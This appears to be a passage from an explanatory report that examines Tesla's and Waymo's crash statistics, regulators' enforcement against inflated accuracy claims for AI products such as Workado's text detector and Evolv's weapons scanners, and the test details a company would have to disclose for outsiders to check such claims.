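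Seven traffic-safety researchers reviewed the study for Reuters. They considered hard braking a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for crash risk, and thought honking and signalling were poor ones. All seven said the study contained no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes, which is Tesla's central claim in Europe. Trained drivers also know the software's weaknesses better than customers do.

At the end of July 2026, Tesla said that FSD was more than 5.2 times safer than manual driving, based on customers' driving in five EU countries. IT之家 reported that FSD had covered 41.9 million kilometres on highways without a major collision, and 23.8 million kilometres on other roads with six collisions.

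Tesla says FSD was 2.8 times safer than manual driving on non-highway roads. With only six collisions, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 7.6, even before allowing for drivers' choice of when to use FSD. For highways Tesla gives a ratio of 8.5, but a ratio can't be calculated from zero collisions, so this figure must include some assumption about collisions that hadn't happened. More driving data would resolve the uncertainty from chance within a year or two, but would not remove the bias from drivers using FSD on easier roads.

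By early October, seven other EU countries had followed the Netherlands, and regulators from all 27 expected to vote on approval for the whole union.

### How safe the software is

In November 2026 Tesla was advertising nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to Motorhead. If the baseline still consists of tow-away crashes, counting only airbag crashes on both sides would reduce this ratio to about three, and adjusting for vehicle age would reduce it further. The ratio of 2.5 within Tesla's own fleet is a better starting point. Most of its known biases favour FSD, so the real benefit is probably smaller, and there may be none. Koopman concluded that a fair comparison could find FSD more dangerous than manual driving.

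A large increase in danger is harder to reconcile with the data. If using FSD doubled the risk of a major collision on the same road in the same conditions, drivers' choices and Tesla's counting rules would have to account for a fivefold difference to produce the published ratio. This is possible because roads vary so much, but if FSD had only a small effect in either direction, those factors would have to account for much less.

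All these figures are for cars with a person at the wheel. When the driver takes over and avoids a crash, no crash is counted against FSD, so a low crash rate may be due as much to the driver as to the software. It is little evidence of how well FSD would drive alone, as it now must in Tesla's driverless robotaxis.

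## Driverless cars: crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo says its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares the number of crashes they had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Reduction |
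|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Anyone injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Waymo's safety page gives the percentages and the differences, such as 55 fewer serious crashes, and the counts in the table follow from these. The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault. Because there were only three serious crashes, the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%, but the gap between 3 and 58 is too large to be due to chance.

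### How Waymo calculates the human baseline

Waymo starts with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, because its own figures cover only surface streets. It then adjusts the data in two ways.

The first is for location. People crash more often per mile in dense districts than in quiet ones, and a taxi service goes where its customers are. Waymo therefore divides each area into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by its own driving there:

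human baseline = sum over all cells of (share of Waymo's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell)

Suppose Waymo drove 80% of its miles in a district where human drivers have five injury crashes per million miles and 20% in a district where they have one. The human baseline, weighted by Waymo's mileage, would be 4.2 injury crashes per million miles, even if most human driving took place in the safer district.

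The second adjustment is for crashes not reported to police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported count by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the counts for airbag or serious-injury crashes. This probably makes its results look worse, since people presumably fail to report some of those crashes too, while robotaxi operators must report all of theirs.

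The baseline doesn't account for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Waymo also acknowledges that a national estimate of unreported crashes may not fit every city.

### Waymo's papers and the Swiss Re study

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers written by Waymo staff. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered 7.1 million driverless miles up to October 2023. It reported 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.8 for human drivers, and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. A second paper extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

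Swiss Re used liability claims instead of police records. Other people file these claims against the driver they blame, or against Waymo if they blame a robotaxi. Waymo reports that over 25.3 million miles, its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The newness of Waymo's cars therefore explains little of its advantage, whereas the age of the average US car was a major flaw in Tesla's comparison.

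The claims study had a different limitation because it mostly counted crashes for which somebody blamed Waymo. If a driver runs into the back of a robotaxi, there may be no claim against the company. The study was also not independent, since Waymo published it and at least four of its six authors were on Waymo's staff.

### The insurance institute's count

At IIHS, the insurers' research institute, Teoh and colleagues reviewed the 1,692 reports that companies filed on highly automated vehicles under the Standing General Order between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates and updates left 977 incidents. They then excluded 241 of those, mostly because the incident happened off public roads, the software wasn't driving or there had been no real crash. In one excluded incident, a car had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

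At the time, the order covered almost any contact, even slight, so the researchers read the remaining 736 accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the disputed cases. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of these 159 crashes, and in 64 of the 89 nobody was in the driver's seat.

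Waymo's cars drove 49.96 million driverless miles in that period, excluding freeways. Human drivers in the same urban areas, also excluding freeways, had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements over 221.992 billion miles.

Waymo: 64 / 49.96 = 1.28 per million miles

Human drivers: 901,525 / 221,992 = 4.06 per million miles

Waymo's crash rate is 0.32 times the human rate, or 68% lower. Almost all the statistical uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes. Dividing and multiplying the observed rate by e^(1.96/√n), where n is the number of crashes, gives the lower and upper ends of a rough 95% confidence interval. With 64 crashes this factor is about 1.28, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.40, which means a crash rate 60% to 75% lower than the human rate.

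| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The two crashes in Austin are too few to show whether the driverless cars crash more or less often than human drivers. Over that distance, two crashes would fit a true rate anywhere from an eighth to nearly four times the human rate.

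The 35% reduction in San Francisco is well below the 90% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo claims for the city. Part of the difference comes from the human crash records. More than half of the human crashes in the San Francisco data injured someone, compared with 29% in Phoenix, so San Francisco police probably record fewer minor crashes. When only injury crashes are counted, Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS data is about 75% below that of human drivers in San Francisco, though this is based on just five crashes.

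The two studies also compare Waymo with different groups of human drivers. IIHS used the whole San Francisco urban area, which includes Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city itself. The human injury rate is about 1.3 per million miles in the IIHS data and 6.7 in Waymo's. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of only 1.5. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from weighting the baseline towards the dense streets that Waymo's cars use.

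Waymo's weighting is reasonable, but its headline figures depend on it. IIHS found that human drivers had about 1.5 injury crashes per million miles across all four cities, compared with 3.8 in Waymo's baseline. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 82% lower than its baseline, but would be about 55% lower than the IIHS figure. IIHS reported a reduction in injury crashes of 81%, nearly the same as Waymo's, only because it also left out many of Waymo's minor injury crashes, such as those in which someone complained of pain but then left the scene.

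The study provides little evidence about Waymo's claims for pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists, but Teoh and colleagues found only one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes. The cyclist crash rate was 19% above the human rate, with a plausible range from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. The study also ends in 2024, so it covers less than a fifth of the miles behind Waymo's current figures.

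### Judgement and the company's own reports

The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on a subjective judgment about which crashes a person would have reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads in the study. Counting all of them puts Waymo's crash rate 83% above the human rate, although most were trivial contacts of a kind that rarely enters police records. The rate falls to 88% below the human rate if the count includes only the 25 crashes classed as a clear "yes", meaning a person would have reported them.

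To match the human rate, Waymo would have needed 203 reportable crashes, which means the researchers would have had to misjudge 139 of the 308 they rejected. As a check, they looked at how often the reports mentioned police involvement, and found it in 16% of the "no" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases. If those shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved in about 82 of the 372 crashes, which would make Waymo's rate about 60% lower than the human one.

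Jang (2026) repeated the exercise with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (ADS stands for automated driving system). Given similar written rules, the model classified 26.8% of the incidents as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the researchers' 21.6%. Increasing Waymo's 64 crashes in the same proportion would give 79, and a crash rate 61% lower than human drivers' rate.

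Both readings rely on accounts that the operators wrote. According to Teoh and colleagues, nearly all of the accounts had some text blacked out, and some were blacked out completely. The wording can also mislead a reader about who hit whom. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but Jang's model, using the operators' accounts, classified only seven of them that way. This is a reason to distrust findings from the accounts about who struck whom, but it doesn't affect the total number of crashes.

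Waymo has some reason to report crashes honestly, because NHTSA can investigate missing reports and other people in a serious crash may go to the police or an insurer. The mileage it reports has no similar outside check.

### Empty cars and rear-end crashes

Robotaxis drive empty on their way to customers, and the car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes. Having no one inside to injure lowers the injury rate, but it doesn't affect the 68% figure, which counts crashes whether or not anyone was hurt.

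In the IIHS data, 15 of the 33 occupied Waymo cars were in crashes with an injury or an outcome the report didn't make clear, compared with six of the 31 empty ones. If the empty cars had been in such crashes as often as the occupied ones, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21, and Waymo's rate for these crashes would have been 66% below the human rate instead of 75%.

Jang found a similar effect across all the companies. Among driverless crashes above a minimum severity, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. When the driverless car had a passenger on board, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference.

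Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside its cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injuries, which is good evidence that empty seats aren't the main explanation. Having no driver to injure is also a real benefit, as long as robotaxis don't add too much traffic by driving empty. With a crash rate 82% lower, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

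Critics also suspect that robotaxis brake in ways that other drivers don't expect. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars were hit from behind in two-vehicle collisions 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars. These collisions still made up 20% of Waymo's crashes, about twice the human share, because its rates of other crashes were even further below the human rates. The 40% estimate is based on only 13 collisions, and its confidence interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often, so Waymo's cars may be hit from behind as often as human-driven ones.

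Waymo's larger dataset shows the same pattern. It lists 88 rear-end crashes that caused injuries, 48% fewer than human drivers would have had. The reduction at intersections was 96%. Waymo's driving style may cause some rear-end crashes, but it has prevented far more crashes of other kinds.

### The average human driver

The human baseline includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average doesn't make a robotaxi "safe", and that it is equally legitimate to compare it with how well a person could drive. Waymo says it chose the average to measure its effect on the roads as they are. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate.

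Removing bad drivers' crashes from the human baseline would lower it to Waymo's rate only if those drivers had at least 68% of all crashes. The share would have to be even higher if their miles were removed too. Drunk drivers alone are very unlikely to have that many crashes. Drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers together might come closer, so a careful human driver could be nearly as safe as Waymo's software, or safer.

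Waymo's cars also evidently did a larger share of their driving on slow streets than human drivers did. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, although the human records often omit the limit. IIHS couldn't adjust for this because neither Waymo nor the government publishes mileage by speed limit.

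### Deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a long record without one is weak evidence of safety. If a fleet averages r fatal crashes per mile, the probability that it drives n miles without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n miles with no fatal crashes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, a bound statisticians call the rule of three.

Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or once every 45 million miles. A fleet would have to drive three times that distance, about 136 million miles, without a fatal crash to show that its rate was below the human one. Showing that its rate was less than half the human rate would take about 272 million miles. A single fatal crash, even one that somebody else caused, would raise the 136 million miles to about 215 million.

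No driverless Waymo car was in a fatal crash during the 50 million miles that IIHS studied, but human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of also having none over that distance. At the human rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have produced about six fatal crashes. Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for fatal crashes, and says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference from human drivers. It includes them in its count of crashes with a serious injury or worse, which stands at three. At most three crashes were therefore fatal, unless there were others for which Waymo couldn't obtain a police report.

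If none of the three crashes was fatal, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit on Waymo's fatal crash rate of about half the human rate. If all three were fatal, the evidence for a lower rate would be weak, because a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time. The low number of serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but Waymo's published figures don't yet establish one.

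Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the company's own simulator.

### Comparing crash types without mileage

Jang compared kinds of crash instead of crash rates, so he didn't need mileage. He used 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, from every company that filed reports, and compared the driverless ones with a national sample of police-reported crashes by human drivers.

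Jang found two differences under every definition of a reportable crash he used. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path, typically by turning left in front of oncoming traffic, made up a share of driverless crashes that was less than half their share of human ones. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share, at between 19% and 56% of the human share. The single-vehicle finding is firmer because Jang could check the language model's labels for those crashes against coded data, but had no direct check for turns.

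In rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the two are equally common. Jang determined which vehicle hit which from the recorded points of contact, not from the operators' accounts. The driverless car was stationary in 52% of its rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human drivers, so stopping in odd places doesn't seem to be the main cause. Abrupt braking could still play a part, since a car that is slowing down isn't stationary.

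Shares of crashes by type can't show whether robotaxis crash more or less often overall. A small share of single-vehicle crashes could mean that a company has few of them or that it has many crashes of other kinds. Waymo does have few, with 97% fewer single-vehicle injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

Jang also found that towing is a misleading sign of severity in the federal data. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle was towed in 159. Operators have a robotaxi towed if it can't resume driving itself, even if it has little damage, so judging severity by towing makes robotaxi crashes look more serious than they are.

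### Cruise and Tesla

Cruise, a General Motors company, ran driverless cars mainly in San Francisco until October 2023. It stopped after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise later settled with NHTSA, through a consent order, for failing to report that crash fully. The case shows how much the federal crash data depend on operators' honesty.

Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that a person might have reported to the police, 32 of them in San Francisco. They couldn't calculate a crash rate because they didn't know how far the cars had driven. Cruise would have needed to drive about 12 million miles in San Francisco to match the human rate in their data for the city, almost five times as far as Waymo drove there in 2023. Cruise probably did worse than human drivers by this measure, although the human rate in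 those data is low.

Cruise's crashes were also more serious on average. Of all its reported incidents, with or without a human supervisor, 35% were possibly worth reporting to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Waymo's low crash rate is therefore not evidence that driverless cars in general are safer than human drivers.

Tesla has released occasional mileage totals for its robotaxis. According to Futurism's *Wreck Less*, the company reported three crashes in its first month, when 10 to 20 cars covered about 7,000 miles. That is roughly 430 crashes per million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had about 7 per million in the IIHS data, which counted even the slightest contacts. A rate based on three crashes is very uncertain, but even its lower confidence bound, about 90 per million, is far above Waymo's figure. The first month, with so few cars, is a poor guide to how the service performs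 now.

In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if "notable" covers every crash that a person would report to the police, the distance is too short to show that the robotaxis crash less often than human drivers. By the rule of three, their true rate could be as high as 7.9 crashes per million miles, more than twice the human rate in Austin.

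More recent crash counts have no matching mileage figures. Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that Tesla's Cybercabs, which it built as robotaxis, had eight crashes in their first two months of service. In an October document about alleged speeding in school zones, NHTSA (2026) estimated that there were 1,000 Tesla robotaxis, including Cybercabs and Model Ys.

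Outsiders have to guess how many Cybercabs were driving and how far. If 500 Cybercabs each drove 100 miles a day for 60 days, eight crashes would be 2.7 per million miles, below the human rate in Austin. If 100 Cybercabs each drove 50 miles a day over the same period, the rate would be 27 per million. Both guesses fit NHTSA's estimate of the fleet. Motorhead concluded in November that Tesla's robotaxi crashes were increasing faster than its mileage, but that conclusion depends on accurate mileage figures.

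## What regulators and courts found when they demanded the evidence

Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a reliable crash rate for its robotaxis until the company releases their mileage. But the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, can legally compel businesses to hand over documents. Its investigators can therefore learn what evidence a company had when it published an accuracy figure, which no outside test reveals.

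### The duty to hold evidence

US advertising law requires companies to have adequate evidence for a factual claim before they make it, which is known as substantiation. The FTC's *Complaint* against Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text, alleged that an accuracy claim was false or misleading, or that Workado had not substantiated it when it was made. The FTC can win on lack of substantiation without proving a figure wrong, so a company that guessed 98% and happened to be right would still have broken the law.

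The FTC's *Decision and Order* in the same case requires "competent and reliable evidence" for any future claim, meaning tests, research or other evidence based on professional expertise. Qualified people must have done and evaluated the work objectively, and their profession must generally accept that such work gives accurate results. If experts in the field would expect scientific evidence, only tests, analyses, research and studies count.

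The evidence must also be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness when considered alongside all the other relevant evidence, so a company can't rely on one good result and ignore several bad ones. The timeliness condition should also stop it from quoting an old test of software it has since replaced. But the standard doesn't require an outsider to run the test or the company to publish it.

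### Workado's detector of AI-written text

Until June 2024, Workado's website advertised that its AI detector, which cost $49 a month for unlimited use, could tell human from AI-written text with 98% accuracy, or 98.3% in some places. The company said the detector worked on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that its training material included blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. One advertisement presented false alarms as a strength, saying the detector would flag human writing if it sounded robotic.

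Workado had neither built nor tested the underlying model. According to the FTC, students in Norway made it for an undergraduate thesis and posted it on Hugging Face, where anyone could download it. They had trained it to distinguish research abstracts written by people from those written by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% figure came from their test on academic text.

The students had also published results for non-academic text, where their best accuracy was 74.5% and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. A model trained on human-written and AI-written abstracts learns whatever separates the two sets. Abstracts are short, formal and similar in structure, so the clues that give away an AI-written abstract may be missing from an AI-written blog post. Workado used the students' accuracy figure for abstracts to promote a tool for checking marketing copy.

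The FTC then misdescribed the students' results itself. Its FTC press release gave the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content as 53%, but that figure is the model's sensitivity to AI-written text. If half the texts in the test were AI-written and both figures come from the same test, the share of human texts it correctly cleared follows from the accuracy:

74.5% = (53.2% + share of human texts cleared) / 2

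Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* quotes Chris Mufarrige, director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, as saying that the detection model did "no better than a coin toss". That is nearly true for a marketer who wants to know whether AI-written copy will be recognised. But a coin toss would also flag half of all human writing as AI-written, and the model apparently flagged about 4%.

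Even a 4% false-alarm rate can do harm. If a magazine received 1,000 articles, 100 of them AI-written, the detector would at these rates flag about 53 of the AI-written articles and 38 of the human ones, so about two in five of the writers flagged would be innocent.

The press release also called the testing independent. The students were independent of Workado, but they were testing their own model. The complaint mentions no test by the FTC. It shows that Workado had no basis for advertising 98% accuracy, but gives only a rough idea of how accurate the detector was on customers' texts.

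Workado accepted the FTC's August 2025 order without admitting or denying the allegations. The order includes no fine or refund. It bars Workado from making unsupported claims about its detectors, and it required the company to tell its subscribers by email that the FTC had found no proof for the 98% figure. For any new claim, Workado must keep its test data, its reasons for thinking the data suit the product's expected use, and any evidence that contradicts the claim.

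The privacy group EPIC (2025) praised the case but wanted the FTC to require outside testing of Workado's detector. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for the same, and also wanted Workado to publish the detector's accuracy on its website. The FTC declined, replying that the order already offered substantial protection. The order's definitions refer to a provision titled "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence" that the order does not contain. Workado can therefore keep its future test results private unless the FTC asks for them.

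### Face recognition and weapons scanners

IntelliVision, which sells face-recognition software, claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias". In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for either claim. It also alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate support for saying that a photo or video couldn't fool the software, according to the FTC's announcement of the final order.

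IntelliVision said it had trained its software on millions of faces. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that the images came from about 100,000 people and that test results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology undermined the company's claims.

No practical test could have proved zero bias anyway. If software made no errors on 1,000 people from each of two groups, its true error rate could still be about 0.3% for one group and close to zero for the other. A company can instead honestly report how large a difference its test would have detected.

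Under the FTC order, IntelliVision may claim its facial recognition technology is unbiased only if it has "competent and reliable testing", according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech's Unbacked Claims* (2024). The order became final in January 2025 and lasts 20 years, as Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* notes.

Evolv sold AI weapons scanners to schools and stadiums. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* lists the company's main claims: the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items such as laptops and water bottles, and cut staffing costs by 70%. The FTC alleged that the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a school stabbing.

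The school then made its scanner more sensitive, which led to a 50% false-alarm rate, according to Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies*. If that means half of everyone screened set off a false alarm, a school with 1,000 students would have to search about 500 of them every morning. Evolv had advertised that its scanners missed few weapons and raised few false alarms, but the school could reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Hospitals face the same choice when they set the cut-off on software that reads medical scans.

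Evolv's customers also had incomplete information about an outside test. In a 2021 trial at a football stadium in Columbus, Ohio, the scanners missed two small handguns and detected knives only 58% of the time. Sports Litigation Alert reports an allegation that Evolv removed negative findings from a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, publishing only 25 of its 52 pages.

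In its complaint, as quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, the FTC also called the difference between a "weapons detection" system and a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanners detect only metal.

The settlement bars Evolv from making false claims about weapons detection, false alarms and comparisons with metal detectors. The FTC says it also covers claims about screening speed, labour costs and the results of any testing. The settlement also let some schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Commissioner Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but opposed this remedy. IntelliVision and Evolv both settled, so no judge decided whether the FTC's allegations against them were true.

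### Pieces Technologies and its error rate

States can also act under their own consumer laws. Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the software had generated more than 5.4 million inpatient summaries. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below the equivalent limit of 1 per 100,000.

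If the rate is per summary, Pieces was claiming fewer than 54 severe errors in those 5.4 million summaries. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to show that the rate was below 1 per 100,000. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. A company could use software to pick out suspicious summaries for review, but the reviewers would then miss any error that the software missed.

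The Texas Attorney General investigated Pieces and alleged that the company had made deceptive claims about accuracy while at least four major Texas hospitals were using its product. The state called the advertised error rate "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, but did not publish one of its own.

Under the September 2024 settlement, Pieces must either explain in its advertising what its accuracy metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Allowing this choice weakens the settlement, because an explanation would let hospitals see what Pieces counts as "severe", but only an audit would test whether the number is right.

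Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The agreement lasts five years, but the state can end it after one year if Pieces asks.

Both sides could be partly right if Pieces counted correctly under a narrow definition of a severe hallucination but hospitals took the figure to cover any dangerous mistake. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened without the definition and the underlying counts.

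### Tesla's product names in California

In December 2025 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ruled that Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading and broke state law. According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the case also concerned a statement on Tesla's website that its system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla's cars could not drive themselves when the company published that statement, and they still needed a supervising driver at the time of the ruling.

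The DMV only had to decide what the names and descriptions implied Tesla's cars could do, and whether the cars could do it. The ruling did not cover Tesla's crash statistics, so it neither supports nor undermines the company's claims about safety.

In its defence, Tesla pointed out that the DMV had known about the two names since the company began using them in 2014 and 2016, and argued that the case violated its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reported that an administrative judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2024. The judge held a five-day hearing in July 2025.

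The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV accepted the findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing and avoided the suspension, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already changed the name of its Full Self-Driving product to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

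In February 2026, Tesla asked a Los Angeles court to overturn the order, which it said had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*).

Customers have had less success against Tesla than the DMV has. In a quarterly report, Tesla (2026) describes a federal lawsuit that buyers filed in September 2022 over its driver-assistance claims. The judge sent four of the five original plaintiffs to arbitration, a private alternative to court. In August 2025, the judge allowed the remaining plaintiff to represent a limited group of California customers. An appeals court reversed that decision in October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

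Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the appeals court found no proof that every customer in the group had seen the same allegedly false statement about the cars' hardware. The court decided whether the customers could sue together and left open whether the statement was true. Few buyers would find it worthwhile to sue alone over the price of a software option, so a trial is now less likely to settle that question.

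In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash that killed one person while Autopilot was in use. The jury put total compensatory damages at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla has appealed. The verdict covers a single crash, so it provides no information about crash rates. A shareholder lawsuit over the alleged effectiveness of Autopilot, FSD and the robotaxis addresses Tesla's performance claims more directly, but in April 2026 the company asked the court to dismiss it.

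### What the public learns from a settlement

Investigators may see a company's test results, but the public seldom does. Workado's case is unusually informative only because the students had already posted their own test results online. Companies also settle for reasons other than guilt, such as the cost of a trial, so a settlement is weaker evidence than a court's finding.

Enforcement is also slow. The Workado order came 14 months after the company stopped advertising the 98% figure. California's ruling came more than four years after the advertisements it concerned, and 11 years after Tesla introduced the name "Autopilot". According to StateScoop, the FTC began investigating Evolv in October 2023, about a year before the settlement. By the time an agency acts, customers have often bought the product, and the company may have replaced the version it advertised.

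Regulators, like journalists and academics, tend to choose claims that already look weak. Workado had taken its figure from elsewhere, and IntelliVision allegedly had no evidence for "zero bias". It would be much harder to prosecute a company that had run a real but flattering test, as Microsoft did when it measured human transcribers.

### The FTC's approach by late 2026

The FTC kept bringing such cases after its leadership changed. In autumn 2024 it announced Operation AI Comply, a set of five actions against deceptive uses of AI or deceptive claims about it. All five commissioners supported the Evolv settlement that November. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) describes the first charge as concerning false and unsubstantiated claims about the scanners' effectiveness. Ferguson was chairman by August 2025, when the FTC issued the Workado order on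 similar grounds.

The Workado and IntelliVision orders are due to run until 2045. Workado had to send the FTC its first sworn compliance report in August 2026, but these reports don't have to include test results. Other companies must also hold evidence for their claims, but they don't have to show it to the FTC unless it investigates them.

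## What a company would have to disclose for its claim to be checked

Outsiders could check many accuracy claims if companies published a few more facts about their tests. Most companies already have these facts. A company that advertises a crash rate must have counted the crashes and the miles, and one that advertises an error rate knows which recordings it used.

### Ten disclosures

Each disclosure in this table would have prevented or exposed a problem in an earlier case.

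| Disclosure | Case that shows the need for it |
|---|---|
| Exact task and product version | The o3 model that OpenAI released was not the one behind its 25% mathematics score |
| Source of the test data, and any overlap with the training data | 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test also appeared in training recordings |
| How the company measured the human baseline | Transcribers had an error rate of 11.3% on CallHome in Microsoft's measurement, but 6.8% in IBM's |
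| Counts as well as rates | The 40% fall in Tesla's crash rate collapsed once a lawsuit produced the counts |
| Exposure | Eight Cybercab crashes could mean 2.7 or 27 per million miles |
| Exclusions | Google tested its retinal software on gradable images, but Thai clinics also had unclear ones |
| Results by subgroup and site | Speech services had an average error rate of 35% for black speakers and 19% for white speakers |
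| Confidence intervals | Tesla's "2.8 times safer" on ordinary European roads rested on six collisions |
| Funding and control of the test | Readers did not know that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath |
| A way for outsiders to repeat the test | Microsoft's description of its text clean-up was too brief for others to reproduce its error rates |

Counts are probably the most useful of the ten, because readers can calculate several other figures from them. For a medical test, readers can calculate the sensitivity and specificity from four counts: ill people flagged, ill people missed, healthy people flagged and healthy people cleared. A clinic that knows how common the disease is among its own patients can then work out what share of the people flagged would be ill.

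Counts also let readers estimate how much chance could have affected a reported percentage. The most sensitive product in the Sheffield X-ray comparison found 56 of 72 cancers, or 78%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 86%. A company whose product found seven of nine cancers could also advertise 78%, but its interval would be 45% to 94%.

These intervals assume that the cases are independent. Words from the same phone call are not independent, because one mumbling speaker can cause dozens of errors. Scans of the same patient are not independent either. A company should therefore also say how many speakers or patients its figure covers.

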